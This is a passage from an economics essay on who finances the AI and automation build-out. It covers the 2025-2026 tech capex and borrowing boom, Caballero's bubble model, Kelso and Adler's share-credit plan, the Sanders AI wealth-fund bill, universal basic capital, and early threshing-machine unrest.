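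| Effect on investment of giving workers more to spend | Falls | Rises |

The last row follows from Fornaro and Wolf's analysis of wage subsidies. At full employment, more consumption forces the central bank to raise interest rates, which reduces investment. In a slump, more consumption gives firms a reason to expand.

Until about 2020, American interest rates suggested too much saving. Liberty Street Economics' *The R*–Labor Share Nexus* (2026) reports that estimates of the natural rate ranged from 2.5% to 4% between 1970 and 2000 and have since fallen to about 1%. The labour share fell over the same period. On average, when the natural rate is one percentage point lower, the labour share is about 2.5 points lower. This pattern fits the explanation that income shifting to owners lowered interest rates, but does not prove it, because slower growth and longer lives could have reduced both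 the natural rate and the labour share. Benzell and colleagues, by contrast, had to treat falling rates as a puzzle.

The natural rate has risen again since 2020, but AI news does not explain the rise. Christensen and Rudebusch (2026), in "Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r*?", added up the changes in four estimates of the natural rate over the three-day periods around major AI releases. In the first half of the decade, the estimates fell by a total of 0.23 to 0.35 percentage points in these periods. One would expect a fall if investors thought AI would increase saving, but other explanations are possible, and other factors more than offset the fall.

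There is also little sign of idle capacity. *Productivity-Driven Growth Confronts Elevated Inflation* (Li, 2026) reports that American output grew by 2.1% in the year to mid-2026, about its trend rate, with inflation at 3.7% in July and the labour market roughly in balance. An economy with far too little spending would normally have high unemployment and low inflation.

Timing makes the test harder to apply. In Caballero's model and in Fornaro and Wolf's, interest rates rise while firms are building and fall only later, once the new capital is in place and owners receive more of the income. Fornaro and Wolf expect inflation at first, because full employment requires lower real wages and employers rarely cut pay in money terms. High interest rates during a construction boom are therefore consistent with either problem. Rates after the boom would be a clearer sign. If they stayed high while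 firms struggled to finance profitable projects, there would probably be too little saving. If they fell towards zero while data centres and factories stood idle, there would be too little spending.

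## Who is paying for the AI build-out of 2025 and 2026?

The boom in data-centre construction shows how companies finance automation while most people still earn wages. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts the combined capital spending of Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent company), Meta and Microsoft at more than $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up 84% from a year earlier. For all of 2026, Amazon expects to spend about $220 billion, Alphabet $195–205 billion, Microsoft $170 billion and Meta $135–145 billion, a total of $720–740 billion.

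The big American technology companies spent about $420 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026). That figure is not quite comparable with their total capital spending, some of which has little to do with AI. Amazon's budget, for example, also covers satellites (D'Innocenzio, 2026, *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*).

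### Cash from existing businesses

The four companies still get most of their money from their own operations. Operating cash flow is the cash a business brings in after paying its running costs, and free cash flow is what remains after it has also bought property and equipment. A company with negative free cash flow has to borrow, sell shares or draw on its reserves.

Amazon (2026) reported positive free cash flow for 2025 but a large outflow in its third-quarter results. It attributed the outflow mainly to investment in AI.

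| 12 months to | Operating cash flow | Net purchases of property and equipment | Free cash flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | $115.9 billion | $77.7 billion | $38.2 billion |
| December 2025 | $139.5 billion | $128.3 billion | $11.2 billion |
| September 2026 | $168.3 billion | $210.7 billion | −$42.4 billion |

In the latest period, Amazon's operating cash flow covered 80% of its capital spending. Operating cash flow rose 29% in a year, but capital spending rose 82%. Alphabet's operating cash flow covered about 82% of its capital spending in the third quarter, though a European fine and a large payment for inventory made that share lower than usual.

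The four companies had combined free cash flow of $62 billion over the 12 months to September 2026, down from $209 billion a year earlier. As a group they could still pay for their equipment out of operating cash flow, but in the latest quarter free cash flow was negative at Amazon, Alphabet and Meta. According to Liberty Street Economics' *AI’s Macroeconomic Challenges and Promises* (2026), capital spending overtook operating cash flow in late 2025. This probably refers to a different group of firms, since the post's investment figures include OpenAI, Anthropic and Oracle but not Microsoft.

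### Bonds and private lenders

The largest cloud companies sold nearly $220 billion of bonds between January and mid-August 2026, compared with $108 billion in all of 2025. These figures come from Bloomberg data in 金融界's *科技巨头融资洪流屡创纪录，30年期美债收益率创近20年来新高! AI超级周期迈入“资本即算力”新阶段* (2026), an article on a Chinese financial news site. The five largest companies sold only about $28 billion of bonds a year between 2020 and 2024, according to Bank of America figures cited in the same article.

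Data-centre developers borrow heavily too. Together with the cloud companies, they had sold almost $368 billion of bonds by late October, more than six times as much as a year earlier, according to 金融界's *AI融资热潮席卷全球债市！年内发行规模达6.61万亿美元创历史新高 科技巨头成借债主力* (2026). That was about a third of the growth in bond sales worldwide, but only 6% of the $6.61 trillion that companies, banks and governments raised.

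Broader measures include riskier bonds and other kinds of debt. Goldman Sachs counted $489 billion of AI-related debt by July, of which cloud companies had issued about 40% directly, according to 中财网's *AI债务发行爆棚 科技巨头2026年已达4890亿美元* (2026). EconoTimes' *AI-Related Debt Issuance Estimate Reaches $599 Billion in 2026* (2026) reports that a Federal Reserve measure of debt related to advanced computing had passed $680 billion by October, compared with $130 billion in all of 2023. These totals overlap, so adding them together would count some debt twice.

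Some of the borrowing is outside the public bond market. Goldman Sachs counted nearly $200 billion of private-market deals for data centres between early 2025 and July 2026. *Will AI Investments Pay Off?* (Wells, 2026) reports that in one of the first large deals, Meta arranged a $29 billion data-centre expansion with $26 billion of debt and $3 billion of equity. Fitzgerald describes a similar arrangement for projects in Louisiana and Texas that are expected to cost $41 billion. Meta is to provide 20% of the money and rent the buildings from 2028 and 2029, so outside investors have to provide about $33 billion.

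### Suppliers, shareholders and governments

Companies in the AI industry also finance one another. Suppose a chip maker invests $10 billion in an AI developer, which spends it renting servers. The cloud company that owns the servers then spends the $10 billion on the chip maker's chips. The chip maker has its money back and can report $10 billion of sales, although no outside customer has paid for anything. The Bank of England warns that such circular financing can obscure who bears the risk, since a large firm may be an investor, customer and supplier at once. Amazon, for instance, owns a stake in Anthropic and sells access to its models.

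Young companies rely more on selling new shares because they have little cash flow to spend or borrow against. Elon Musk's xAI, for example, financed a $20 billion purchase of Nvidia chips with $7.5 billion of equity, more than a third of the total, and up to $12.5 billion of debt.

Direct government investment is small by comparison, at least outside China. Britain's new fund for AI start-ups has £500 million (about $675 million), less than 0.1% of what the four American companies plan to spend in 2026. Chinese government funds have invested in AI for over a decade. According to a study cited by the Congressional Research Service, 71% of the Chinese AI firms that received both government and private venture capital got the government money first, so public investment may attract private money as well as replace it.

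### Where households come in

Liberty Street Economics lists pension funds, insurers and asset managers as holders of AI companies' bonds, private loans and securities backed by data-centre rents. A teacher who pays into a pension fund may therefore be financing a data centre without knowing it. The debt totals are compiled by borrower, so they do not show how much of the money comes from wage-earners or from abroad.

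Households also own shares in these companies. Eight firms with large AI-related businesses, including Nvidia, Apple and Microsoft, make up more than 40% of the value of the S&P 500, the main index of large American companies. When a worker puts money into a fund that tracks the index, these firms do not receive it, because the fund buys the shares from other investors. But when Amazon spends its profits on servers instead of paying dividends, it is in effect saving on its shareholders' behalf. If pension savers owned a quarter of a company that reinvested $100 billion of profits, $25 billion of that saving would be theirs.

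Some of the profits also come from people spending their wages. Amazon's businesses outside its cloud division, mainly retail, brought in $156 billion of its $202 billion in sales and $10.3 billion of its $28.1 billion in operating income in the third quarter of 2026. Alphabet and Meta earn most of their money from advertising, which firms buy to reach people who can afford the advertised products.

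The boom therefore shows that private investors will finance automation on a very large scale while employees still receive about half of national income. Some of the saving comes from wages, so the boom is not evidence of automation breakaway. It also does not show whether the same companies could finance their investment after wages had collapsed, when shoppers would have less to spend and pension funds would be paying out more than they took in. Sales of AI to other businesses might replace the lost retail and advertising income, but those businesses would also need customers.

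### How a bubble could leave the economy richer

Investors may be paying too much for AI companies. Caballero argues that this could still make the economy permanently richer if the overpricing lasts long enough.

In the model, workers spend their wages and own nothing, while a separate group of owners holds all the capital. The earlier formula for the interest rate, R = ρ/(1 + θW), combines two conditions that hold when the owners' wealth is constant:

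R = ρ − θc, and c = RW,

where c is their consumption. According to the first, their desire for wealth (θ) offsets part of their impatience (ρ), so they are willing to hold capital at a return below ρ. According to the second, they consume exactly what their wealth (W) earns.

If ρ is 6%, as in the earlier example, and wealth rises from 100 to 200 (and θW from 1 to 2), the return owners require falls from 3% to 2%, so their consumption rises only from 3 to 4. As owners get richer, they consume a smaller fraction of their wealth and become willing to finance less profitable projects.

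AI moves income from workers to owners of capital. It also changes the return on additional capital. Normally, each new machine earns less than the last because there are only so many people to work with the machines. AI capital can also do the work of people, so for a while the return stops falling as capital grows. The return starts to fall again once AI reaches limits such as a shortage of data or electric power.

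The economy can settle where capital earns the return its owners require. This can happen at a low level of capital, where owners are not rich enough to accept the return on AI, and at a high level, where they are. Caballero's numerical example sets ρ at 7% and gives the following figures.

| | Low-capital state | High-capital state |
|---|---|---|
| Capital | 100 | 133.3 |
| Output | 100 | 110.8 |
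| Wage | 100 | 103.5 |
| Labour share | 66.7% | 62.3% |
| Interest rate | 3.0% | 2.6% |

A threshold lies between the two states, at a capital stock of about 111. Below it, capital earns less than owners require, so they let it wear out until the stock is back at 100. Above it, capital earns more than they require, so they keep building until the stock reaches 133.3. An economy that starts at 100 therefore needs something to push it past 111. Investors who judge returns correctly will not provide that push, even if they know the high state exists, because the share prices that would justify so much building make sense only once the economy has more capital.

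Overoptimism can provide the push. If investors believe that AI capital earns more than it does, share prices rise, and companies invest more because the market values new capital at more than it costs to build. In the example, investors must overestimate the annual return by at least 0.3 percentage points for the high state to seem reachable. An error that small would move the economy too slowly, so the simulation starts with an error of 5 points. It shrinks as disappointing results come in:

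xₜ = x₀/(1 + h₀t),

where xₜ is the error after t years, x₀ is the initial error and h₀ is how fast investors learn at the start. When h₀ is 0.05, they still overestimate the return by 3.3 points after ten years, and the economy gets past the threshold. When h₀ is 1, the error would be down to about 0.5 points by then, and the transition fails. Share prices then drop to the level appropriate to the low state, and owners stop replacing the extra capital as it wears out. Investors who learn quickly from their mistakes are usually a good thing, but here they can prevent the economy from reaching a state in which both owners and workers would be better off.

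Owners bear the cost whether the transition succeeds or fails. They consume less during the boom to pay for the building, and their shares lose value when investors recognise their mistake. If the transition succeeds, owners at least end up with more capital and higher consumption. Workers' wages never fall below their starting level, even if the transition fails.

This last result depends on workers having no savings and never losing their jobs. In reality, a crash in share prices would reduce many workers' pensions, and some workers would probably be laid off. The model also has no debt, so nobody goes bankrupt.

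Another difficulty is that much AI capital does not last long. The example assumes that 5% of capital wears out each year. Alphabet spends about 65% of its investment in technical infrastructure on servers and networking equipment. It expects this equipment to last six years, which means losing about 17% of its original value each year. If all capital wore out that fast, AI would have to be far more productive than in the example for a high-capital state to exist. A failed AI boom would also leave less behind than the telecoms boom around 2000, to which the Federal Reserve compares the build-out, because the fibre-optic cables from that boom stayed useful for much longer than today's chips are likely to.

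### Has the boom raised interest rates?

In Caballero's model, the high interest rates of the boom are temporary. According to Liberty Street Economics, they could last if AI makes the economy grow faster indefinitely, because the natural rate would then stay higher. If AI instead raises productivity once and for all, the natural rate rises only during the transition.

Long-term interest rates rose in 2026. In August the yield on 30-year US government bonds was close to a 20-year high, which 金融界 attributes partly to borrowing by AI companies. That borrowing probably pushed yields up somewhat, but the timing alone does not show by how much. Governments were also borrowing heavily. According to Orrick's *Fed releases its semiannual Financial Stability Report* (2026), the extra return that investors demand for holding long-term government bonds had already risen in the spring, partly because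 of tensions in the Middle East. Christensen and Rudebusch's finding that AI news does not explain the rise in the natural rate since 2020 is another reason to be cautious about attributing higher yields to AI.

In the spring, companies still appeared able to find lenders. The Federal Reserve reported that the gap between corporate and government bond yields was small by historical standards, and that total business and household debt was still falling relative to GDP. These data end in April, before the record bond sales of the summer. By August, investors had become choosier and were withdrawing more of their initial orders, though companies kept selling bonds.

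Weaker borrowers have less room to take on debt. Oracle's long-term debt rose from $96 billion to $149 billion in a year, while it had only $31 billion in cash. By late July, its share price had fallen by more than half since June, and S&P had cut its credit rating to BBB−, the lowest investment-grade rating. The Bank of England also notes that weaker borrowers pay more to refinance their loans.

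The boom may be using up physical resources faster than savings. Wells reports that consumer prices for RAM, the memory chips in computers and phones, rose by over 170% in a year as AI firms outbid other buyers. Micron, a leading manufacturer, decided to stop selling memory to consumers. More household saving would not have produced more chips straight away, though it would have helped if people had saved by putting off buying a new computer.

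### Who would bear the losses?

Official concern grew during 2026. In February, economists at the Federal Reserve were more worried about share prices than about technology companies' debts (Ma, 2026, *Fed staff are more worried about stock prices than tech debt*). Google sold a 100-year bond that month. The Federal Reserve's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published in May, still described pressure on asset valuations as elevated. For the Federal Reserve's *Near-Term Risks to the Financial System*, staff asked 20 market professionals what worried them most. War and oil prices came first, but AI share prices, debt-financed investment and the effect of AI on jobs were also prominent.

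By November, the warnings also covered obligations that do not appear as debt. EconoTimes reports Federal Reserve figures of more than $1 trillion for leases that have not yet begun and more than $2 trillion for guarantees and other contract commitments. The Bank of England puts the large cloud companies' total potential exposure, including debt, at just over $4 trillion. Alphabet alone had $924 billion of future purchase commitments at the end of September, more than four times its planned capital spending for 2026.

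The companies will receive chips, buildings and electricity in return for this spending, and many of the payments are years away, so these figures are not forecasts of losses. But a company that has promised to buy equipment for several years cannot simply stop if demand is lower than expected. Other firms have also borrowed against these promises. For example, a developer with Meta as a long-term tenant can borrow because lenders expect Meta to keep paying the rent.

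Debt can spread losses well beyond the owners in Caballero's model. A data centre financed like Meta's would have $26 billion of debt and $3 billion of equity. If its value fell by a quarter, or about $7 billion, shareholders would lose their entire $3 billion and lenders would be over $4 billion short, unless Meta or another guarantor made up the difference. The Federal Reserve lists mutual funds, pension funds, insurers, private lenders and banks among those that might bear losses. A pension fund might lose on its shares, bonds and private loans at the same time, because all three depend on the same companies.

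Displacement could also weaken the lenders directly. The Congressional Research Service describes a scenario in which large numbers of workers lose their incomes to AI, spend less and fall behind on their mortgages and other debts. Banks and funds with losses on those loans would probably have less to lend for data centres, even if AI was working well. As of July 2026 there was no evidence that AI had caused widespread disruption in the labour market, so it is not yet known whether the boom's lenders could withstand mass displacement.

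## Who could finance investment if households stopped saving?

Pension funds and insurers can lend only what people have paid into them, so they would run short if households stopped saving. In an economy that produces 100 and invests 20, somebody else would have to save that 20. Firms can do this by keeping their profits, and governments by taxing consumers and buying machines with the money. Other schemes, such as bank credit and public share ownership, mainly affect who pays for the machines and who owns them. They add to saving only if somebody consumes less as a result, or if they put idle workers and materials to use.

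### Profits that companies keep

American corporations financed most of their own investment long before the AI boom. Kelso and Adler (1961) report in *The New Capitalists* that corporations spent $47 billion on capital formation in 1959. About $30.5 billion came from retained profits and money set aside for wear and tear, $13.5 billion from borrowing, and only $2.5 billion from selling new shares.

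When a company keeps 10 of profit instead of paying it out as a dividend, total saving rises by up to 10. The increase is smaller if shareholders spend more in response. The company's shares should gain about 10 in value, and if shareholders feel richer and spend an extra 4 from their bank accounts, total saving rises by only 6.

Unprofitable companies have no profits to reinvest, and even profitable ones could lose theirs if displaced workers stopped buying their products. Kelso and Adler also object that managers who don't have to ask investors for money can use the profits of good years to hide their mistakes, and often build more capacity than customers need.

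Financing investment from retained profits also leaves the distribution of ownership unchanged. According to ImpactAlpha's *Designing broad-based ownership of AI to share power along with wealth*, the richest tenth of American households hold about 90% of shares and mutual funds, and the poorer half hold about 1%. A country that financed automation this way might build plenty of machines while most of its people had no claim on them.

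### Money that banks create

A bank can lend without first collecting savings. When it lends 5 to a company, it creates new money by adding 5 to the company's account. In *Economic Backwardness in Historical Perspective* (1962), the historian Alexander Gerschenkron argued that nineteenth-century German banks used such credit to build industries that the country had too few private fortunes to fund.

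The effect of bank lending depends on whether the economy has idle resources. Suppose it produces 100, households spend 85, firms invest 15, and banks then lend firms another 5 to invest. If builders and steelworks are idle, output can rise to 105 or more and nobody has to consume less. If everyone is already busy, output stays at 100 while spending rises to 105, so prices rise by 5%. Households' 85 then buys what about 81 bought before, and investment rises to about 19 at the old prices.

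Economists have long called this "forced saving", because households consume less without having chosen to. It works only while incomes lag behind prices. If workers win raises that catch up with prices, banks must lend even more to keep investment at 19, and inflation speeds up. Banks that lend this freely may also fail when the projects they finance earn less than expected.

### Taxes and the Soviet record

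A more direct way for a government to force saving is to tax people and invest the money. A tax of 10 on households that save nothing cuts consumption by 10 and frees 10 for investment. If the tax falls on owners who save 35% of their income, they consume 6.5 less and save 3.5 less, so total saving rises by 6.5. If it falls on a company that would have reinvested the whole 10, total saving doesn't change, and the state owns the new machines instead of the company.

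Singapore forced people to save without taking over their capital. By 1984, workers and employers each had to pay 25% of wages into personal accounts at the Central Provident Fund, and workers could use the money for retirement and housing. But a scheme like this collects less as wages shrink, so it would be of little use in a highly automated economy.

The Soviet Union under Stalin went much further. From 1929 the state drove peasants into collective farms, took their grain at very low prices and taxed consumer goods heavily. By Western estimates, investment rose from about an eighth of output in 1928 to about a quarter in 1937, while household consumption fell from around four fifths to just over half.

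Soviet heavy industry grew fast, but at least five million people died in the famine of 1932–33. Many peasants slaughtered their animals rather than surrender them, and others ran out of fodder. The number of cattle fell by almost half in five years. Animals were a large part of farms' capital, so collectivisation destroyed a lot of capital even though it was meant to help build it. Robert Allen concludes in *Farm to Factory* (2003) that collectivisation itself added little to industrial growth.

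Soviet growth later slowed even though investment stayed high. In *The Soviet Economic Decline* (1995), William Easterly and Stanley Fischer attribute much of the slowdown to the difficulty of replacing workers with machines, which meant that each additional machine added less to output. An economy with AI might escape that limit, but it would still have to decide which machines to build. Soviet planners did this badly, partly because no owners or customers could refuse to pay for waste.

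### Public wealth funds

A state can also own capital without planning the economy, by holding shares through a public wealth fund. Norway's fund, built from oil revenue, is worth $2.3 trillion and helps pay for public services, according to Tom's Hardware's *Bernie Sanders pushes for 50 percent public ownership of American AI companies*. Alaska's fund, also built from oil revenue, pays residents a yearly dividend.

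Whether such a fund adds to saving depends on how it acquires its assets. Norway's government saved oil revenue that it could have spent, though part of this saving only replaced the value of the oil it had extracted. The fund invests abroad, so it gives Norwegians a claim on foreign machines but does not finance any at home. A government that borrowed 100 to buy existing shares would add nothing to saving, because the sellers would have 100 in cash instead of shares and nobody would have built a machine.

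*Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) finds that states with adequate taxes can use their budget surpluses to build up a fund of shares. A state that promises everyone an income without enough tax revenue to pay for it has to borrow at an interest rate above its growth rate, so its debt grows faster than its income. In these simulations, investment is whatever output remains after other uses, so more public saving automatically raises it. The results therefore do not show whether firms would want to invest.

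Politicians are also tempted to spend a fund's money. Alaska's dividend was $3,284 a person in 2022 but $1,000 in 2025, according to the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, a 2026 U.S. Senate bill. Since 2016, the state's politicians have set the dividend each year instead of following the old formula, because they also need the money for public services. Norway and Alaska began saving while most people had jobs and oil revenue was plentiful. It would be harder to start a fund after wages had collapsed and displaced workers needed the same revenue to live on.

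### Buying shares on credit

*On the Nature of Economic Growth* describes how newly independent countries short of capital found the Soviet example tempting, and how Western economists looked for a less brutal way to grow. Louis Kelso, a corporate lawyer, and Mortimer Adler, a philosopher, believed they had found one that would also suit the United States.

Kelso and Adler claimed that capital already produced at least 90% of American output and that 5% of households owned nearly all of it, although about 70% of income went to workers. A machine and its operator produce things together, so the 90% is not really a measurement, but the argument depends only on the direction of change. As machines took over, most families would need income from capital, and Kelso and Adler thought conventional finance prevented them from getting it.

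Kelso and Adler give the example of a new lumber mill. Builders and suppliers want to be paid before the mill has sold any lumber, and somebody has to bear the risk that it never earns back its cost. Investors pay these bills and take on the risk using wealth they already have, and in return they own the mill. New capital therefore goes to people who already own capital, even though everyone expects the mill to pay for itself. Kelso and Adler reason that if an insurer took on the risk, a family with no savings could just as well own the mill.

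Under the "financed-capitalist plan", a household would borrow from an ordinary bank to buy a varied portfolio of newly issued shares. The bank would hold the shares as security but could not pursue the household for any shortfall. A new Capital Diffusion Insurance Corporation would cover the bank's losses for a fee, much as the Federal Housing Administration insured mortgages. Banks could exchange the loans for new money at the Federal Reserve. Established companies would have to pay out all their profits as dividends, which would repay the loans.

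Suppose a household borrows 100 at 4% to buy shares that pay 12 a year. In the first year, it uses 4 to pay the interest and 8 to reduce the debt.

| End of year | Debt |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100 |
| 1 | 92.0 |
| 2 | 83.7 |
| 5 | 56.7 |
| 10 | 4.0 |
| 11 | 0 (with 7.9 left over for the household) |

The household repays the debt in a little over ten years and then receives 12 a year, without saving any of its wages. If the shares pay only 8 a year, repayment takes almost 18 years, and if they pay 4, the debt never shrinks. A household that kept half of the 12 to live on would need 28 years. If the companies failed after six years, the household would still owe about 47, and the insurer would have to pay the bank.

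The main objection is that credit can determine who owns the mill but cannot supply the labour and materials to build it. Unless some of these are idle, the economy has to divert them from making consumer goods. Kelso and Adler accepted this where labour, raw materials or know-how were scarce, but they thought such shortages were unusual in America. They cited the Second World War, when investment, consumption and weapons production all grew at once. But the country had entered the war years with high unemployment. Once people were back at work, the government rationed goods and stopped civilian car production, and households saved more than a fifth of their disposable income. The war therefore supports the objection at least as well as it supports the plan.

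Mass displacement would leave many workers idle, but former office workers cannot readily make the memory chips or generate the electricity that AI companies are short of. The idle labour therefore supports Kelso and Adler's argument less than it seems to. They also wanted to reduce consumer credit as lending for shares expanded, to prevent inflation. That would free resources for investment, but only by making people consume less.

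The plan does create some saving, because households cannot spend the dividends that repay their loans. If banks lent 100 every year, repayments on older loans would roughly match the new lending after about a decade. But the plan would also abolish retained profits. Before the plan, for example, a company that earns 12 might have kept 6. While the loan lasts, the household saves at least 8 of the 12, more than the company did. Once the loan is repaid, the household can spend all 12, and saving out of these profits falls to zero.

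Another weakness is that neither the household nor the bank loses much if the shares turn out to be worthless, so neither has a strong reason to choose them carefully. Officials would instead decide which share issues qualified, and could cut off funds to companies they considered monopolies. Kelso and Adler call this umpiring because the government would own nothing, but it would have a lot of influence over who could invest.

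Nobody has tried the full plan. Since 1974, American law has encouraged a narrower version that Kelso also designed, the employee stock ownership plan. A trust borrows money to buy shares in a company on behalf of its employees, and the company repays the loan. Many of these trusts buy existing shares from a retiring owner, which doesn't finance new machines. Employees may also lose their jobs and savings together if the company fails. United Airlines' employees acquired 55% of the company in 1994, and it went bankrupt in 2002.

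### Meade's comparison

In *Efficiency, Equality and the Ownership of Property* (1964), the British economist James Meade feared that automation would leave most output to a few owners, with many people working as their servants. He compared two remedies. In a "property-owning democracy", the state would spread private wealth widely, for example by taxing large inheritances and helping small savers. In a "socialist state", the government would own the capital and could distribute the profits as an equal "social dividend".

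Suppose capital earns 50 and the economy needs to invest 20. A government that owns the capital can reinvest 20 and pay out 30, even if households spend all of what they receive. If families own the capital and save 12% of what it earns, they supply only 6, and the other 14 has to come from elsewhere. But owning capital gives families some independence from the government, whereas under public ownership the same politicians control both people's incomes and the country's investment.

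In *Agathotopia* (1989), Meade suggested that the state own about half of the country's capital and collect the income from it, but leave its management to private firms.

### The Sanders bill

Senator Bernie Sanders also wants the public to own half of the capital, but only in AI companies, and to have control over how they behave. In *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, he argues that the public deserves a share because companies trained their models on humanity's books, art and conversations. He introduced a bill for this in June 2026.

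The bill in the U.S. Senate covers companies that take in more than $200 million a year from AI data centres, AI computing equipment, large AI models or advanced robotics. Each would have to issue as many new shares as it already had and give them to the Treasury, which would leave its existing owners with half of the company. The company would receive no cash for the new shares, so the transfer would not finance any machines.

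*Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from the Office of Senator Bernie Sanders, estimates that paying out 5% of the fund each year could give every American more than $1,000. Under the bill, these payments must not force the fund to sell shares. If the money came from dividends, companies worth $14 trillion would have to pay out $700 billion a year, half of it to private shareholders. That is almost as much as Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft together plan to invest in 2026. The fund's managers could still choose to sell shares, or Congress could pay out less.

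The bill would also make it harder to raise money later. For every share a company sold to investors, it would have to give the Treasury another. Suppose the public already owns half of a company worth 100, and the company sells shares for 10 to build a data centre worth 14. The company is then worth 114, of which the public owns 57. The new investors need shares worth 10, which leaves the original private owners with 47, down from 50. They would lose money even though the data centre is worth more than it cost, and would break even only if it were worth 20. Borrowing and reinvesting profits would not trigger the levy, so it would most affect young companies, which depend on selling shares.

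The president would nominate a seven-member commission from lists submitted by congressional leaders. The commission would vote the public's shares and choose directors, who could put workers' welfare, public safety or the environment ahead of profit. Sanders considers this a main purpose of the bill because it would let the public block harmful decisions. American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition?* argues that putting the government in the boardroom would create perverse incentives.

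One such incentive concerns regulation, since a government that paid voters out of AI profits might hesitate to reduce those profits. Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan* (the co-author is Nathan Sanders, not the senator), suspect that AI companies expect favourable policies worth more than the shares they would give up. Schneier and Sanders would prefer energy taxes and publicly developed AI.

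One practical advantage of a tax paid in shares, according to the tax scholars Bearer-Friend and Polcz, quoted in *Should the Government Control the Major AI Firms?* (Avi-Yonah, 2026), is that companies could no longer report one profit to shareholders and another to the tax authorities. They also note that public pension funds already hold stakes worth hundreds of billions of dollars in private companies.

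The bill may never be tested in practice. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) describes it as unlikely to become law while Republicans control Congress, and the Congressional Research Service notes that companies or their shareholders might challenge it as unconstitutional.

### The Trump administration's proposals

President Trump has also proposed that the government own part of the AI companies, without saying how much or what it would do with its stake. Fortune (2026) reported in June that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick favoured a sovereign wealth fund, while Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted to put the shares into Trump Accounts, a new kind of investment account for children. The administration had released no details as of July, according to the Congressional Research Service.

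The administration has already bought stakes in other industries. Fortune (2026) counts 30 deals worth $27 billion since January 2025, including investments in Intel and U.S. Steel. The government bought its 10% of Intel with $8.9 billion of grants it had awarded but not yet paid out. Unlike the Sanders levy, a purchase of new shares gives the company money to invest. But the government must tax or borrow to get that money, so total saving rises only if somebody consumes less.

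Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, has suggested that each leading AI company give a 5% stake in itself to a public fund, according to the blog post *OpenAI wants to give us 5% of its success*, which cites the *Financial Times*. If all the companies in Sanders' estimate did so, the fund would be worth $700 billion, and paying out 5% of it each year would give each American about $100 a year.

LPE Project's *What a Tax on AI Can Teach the Left* objects that companies could use voluntary stakes to buy weaker regulation, that the shares might carry no votes, and that a later administration could cancel the deals. In June, David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, warned instead against nationalisation and called the Sanders plan for public stakes a "stupidity tax" (Ma, 2026, *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’*).

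### Shares that citizens cannot sell

Scott Stanford objects in *Americans Deserve a Dividend From AI Companies' Riches* that all these plans leave the shares with the government. The alternative is universal basic capital, which gives each citizen a share of the income from capital. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) describes Garman's proposal that large companies transfer part of their shares to a public fund, which would issue equal "supershares" to everyone. Citizens should not be able to sell or accumulate their holdings, or the reduction in inequality would not last.

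Banning citizens from selling their shares would also protect investment. Suppose citizens receive shares worth 100 and sell 30 worth to pay for consumption. If the buyers are rich people who would otherwise have financed new machines with that 30, investment falls by 30. If citizens can't sell their shares, they can spend only the dividends from them. The ban doesn't create saving, though, and people who feel secure may put aside less of their other income.

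The case against inalienable shares is that they are less useful to their owners. A family could not sell them to pay for medical treatment or a new business, or because it distrusted the managers. Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, point out that the state could instead give people cash and let them decide whether to buy capital. They list several reasons the state might not do this, including that people may save too little or invest badly, and that a society in which a few people control most capital may be dangerous for everyone else.

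Trammell and Ho compare these plans by how much control they give citizens. A basic income gives the least, because people depend on the state to keep paying it. A public fund also gives the state votes as a shareholder. Individual shares let citizens vote and collect dividends themselves. At the extreme, citizens could have switches to shut down the machines they own, somewhat as workers can strike. This would be risky, and investors might not want to fund a data centre that thousands of strangers could turn off.

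### Does wider ownership raise or lower saving?

*Who Owns the AI?* (Lagarda, Marin and Verastegui, 2026) studies how the ownership of AI capital affects household income, saving and capital formation. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* treats the study as a complement to its own model, in which saving depends on the type of income but not on who receives it.

If ordinary households save less of their capital income than rich ones do, spreading ownership reduces investment. But ownership can also change the reward for saving. In the model by Bayraktar, the return that households earn on their wealth is

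R = r + θΠ/K,

where r is the ordinary return on capital, Π is the profit from automation, K is the capital stock and θ is the share of the profit that goes to domestic households. If r is 5%, Π is 4 and K is 100, households earn 8% when they own three quarters of the profit, but only 6% when they own one quarter and foreigners own the rest. The higher return gives them more reason to save. This is an argument for owning AI at home, but not necessarily for dividing it equally, since θ is the same whether one family or every family owns the domestic part.

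Wider ownership would not necessarily stop firms from automating too much, either. *The AI Layoff Trap* considers firms that give their profits to workers, who spend part of the money on the industry's products. Each firm then recovers more of the sales it loses by replacing people, and automates a little less. But if there are ten firms and workers spend half their income on these products, even giving workers all the profits would reduce the excess automation by only about 9%.

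How much a public fund saves depends on its payout rule. If a fund earns 5% a year and pays out 5% of its value to people who spend the money, it saves nothing. If it earns 8% and still pays out 5%, it reinvests almost 38% of its income. With any return above about 6.7%, it would save a larger share of its income than the private owners in the earlier breakaway example, who save 25% of their capital income. Keeping to the rule would be difficult, because voters whose wages are falling may prefer a larger payment now to more machines later.

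## Did machines that replaced workers cause unrest in the past?

Every way of financing machines relies on people leaving them alone once they are built. In the second half of 1830, English farm workers attacked 514 threshing machines. This was late in Engels' pause, when profits were rising and wages lagged behind output. *Rage against the Machines* (Caprettini and Voth, 2020) compared thousands of parishes to find out whether the machines caused the riots.

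### Threshing and winter income

Threshing separates grain from its husks. Workers did it by hand, beating the harvested crop with a hinged stick called a flail. It was slow indoor work, done in the months when farms had few other jobs, and it provided up to half of a rural labourer's winter income. A landowner from Canterbury estimated that in a parish without machines, at least fifteen men could find threshing work until May.

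Andrew Meikle invented the first threshing machine in 1786. Early models were expensive and often broke down, but after 1810 they became cheaper and more reliable, and farmers bought more of them. Horse-powered machines raised output per worker about fivefold, and water-powered ones about tenfold. With a horse-powered machine, three people could do the work of the landowner's fifteen workers. Women and boys could operate the machines in place of men.

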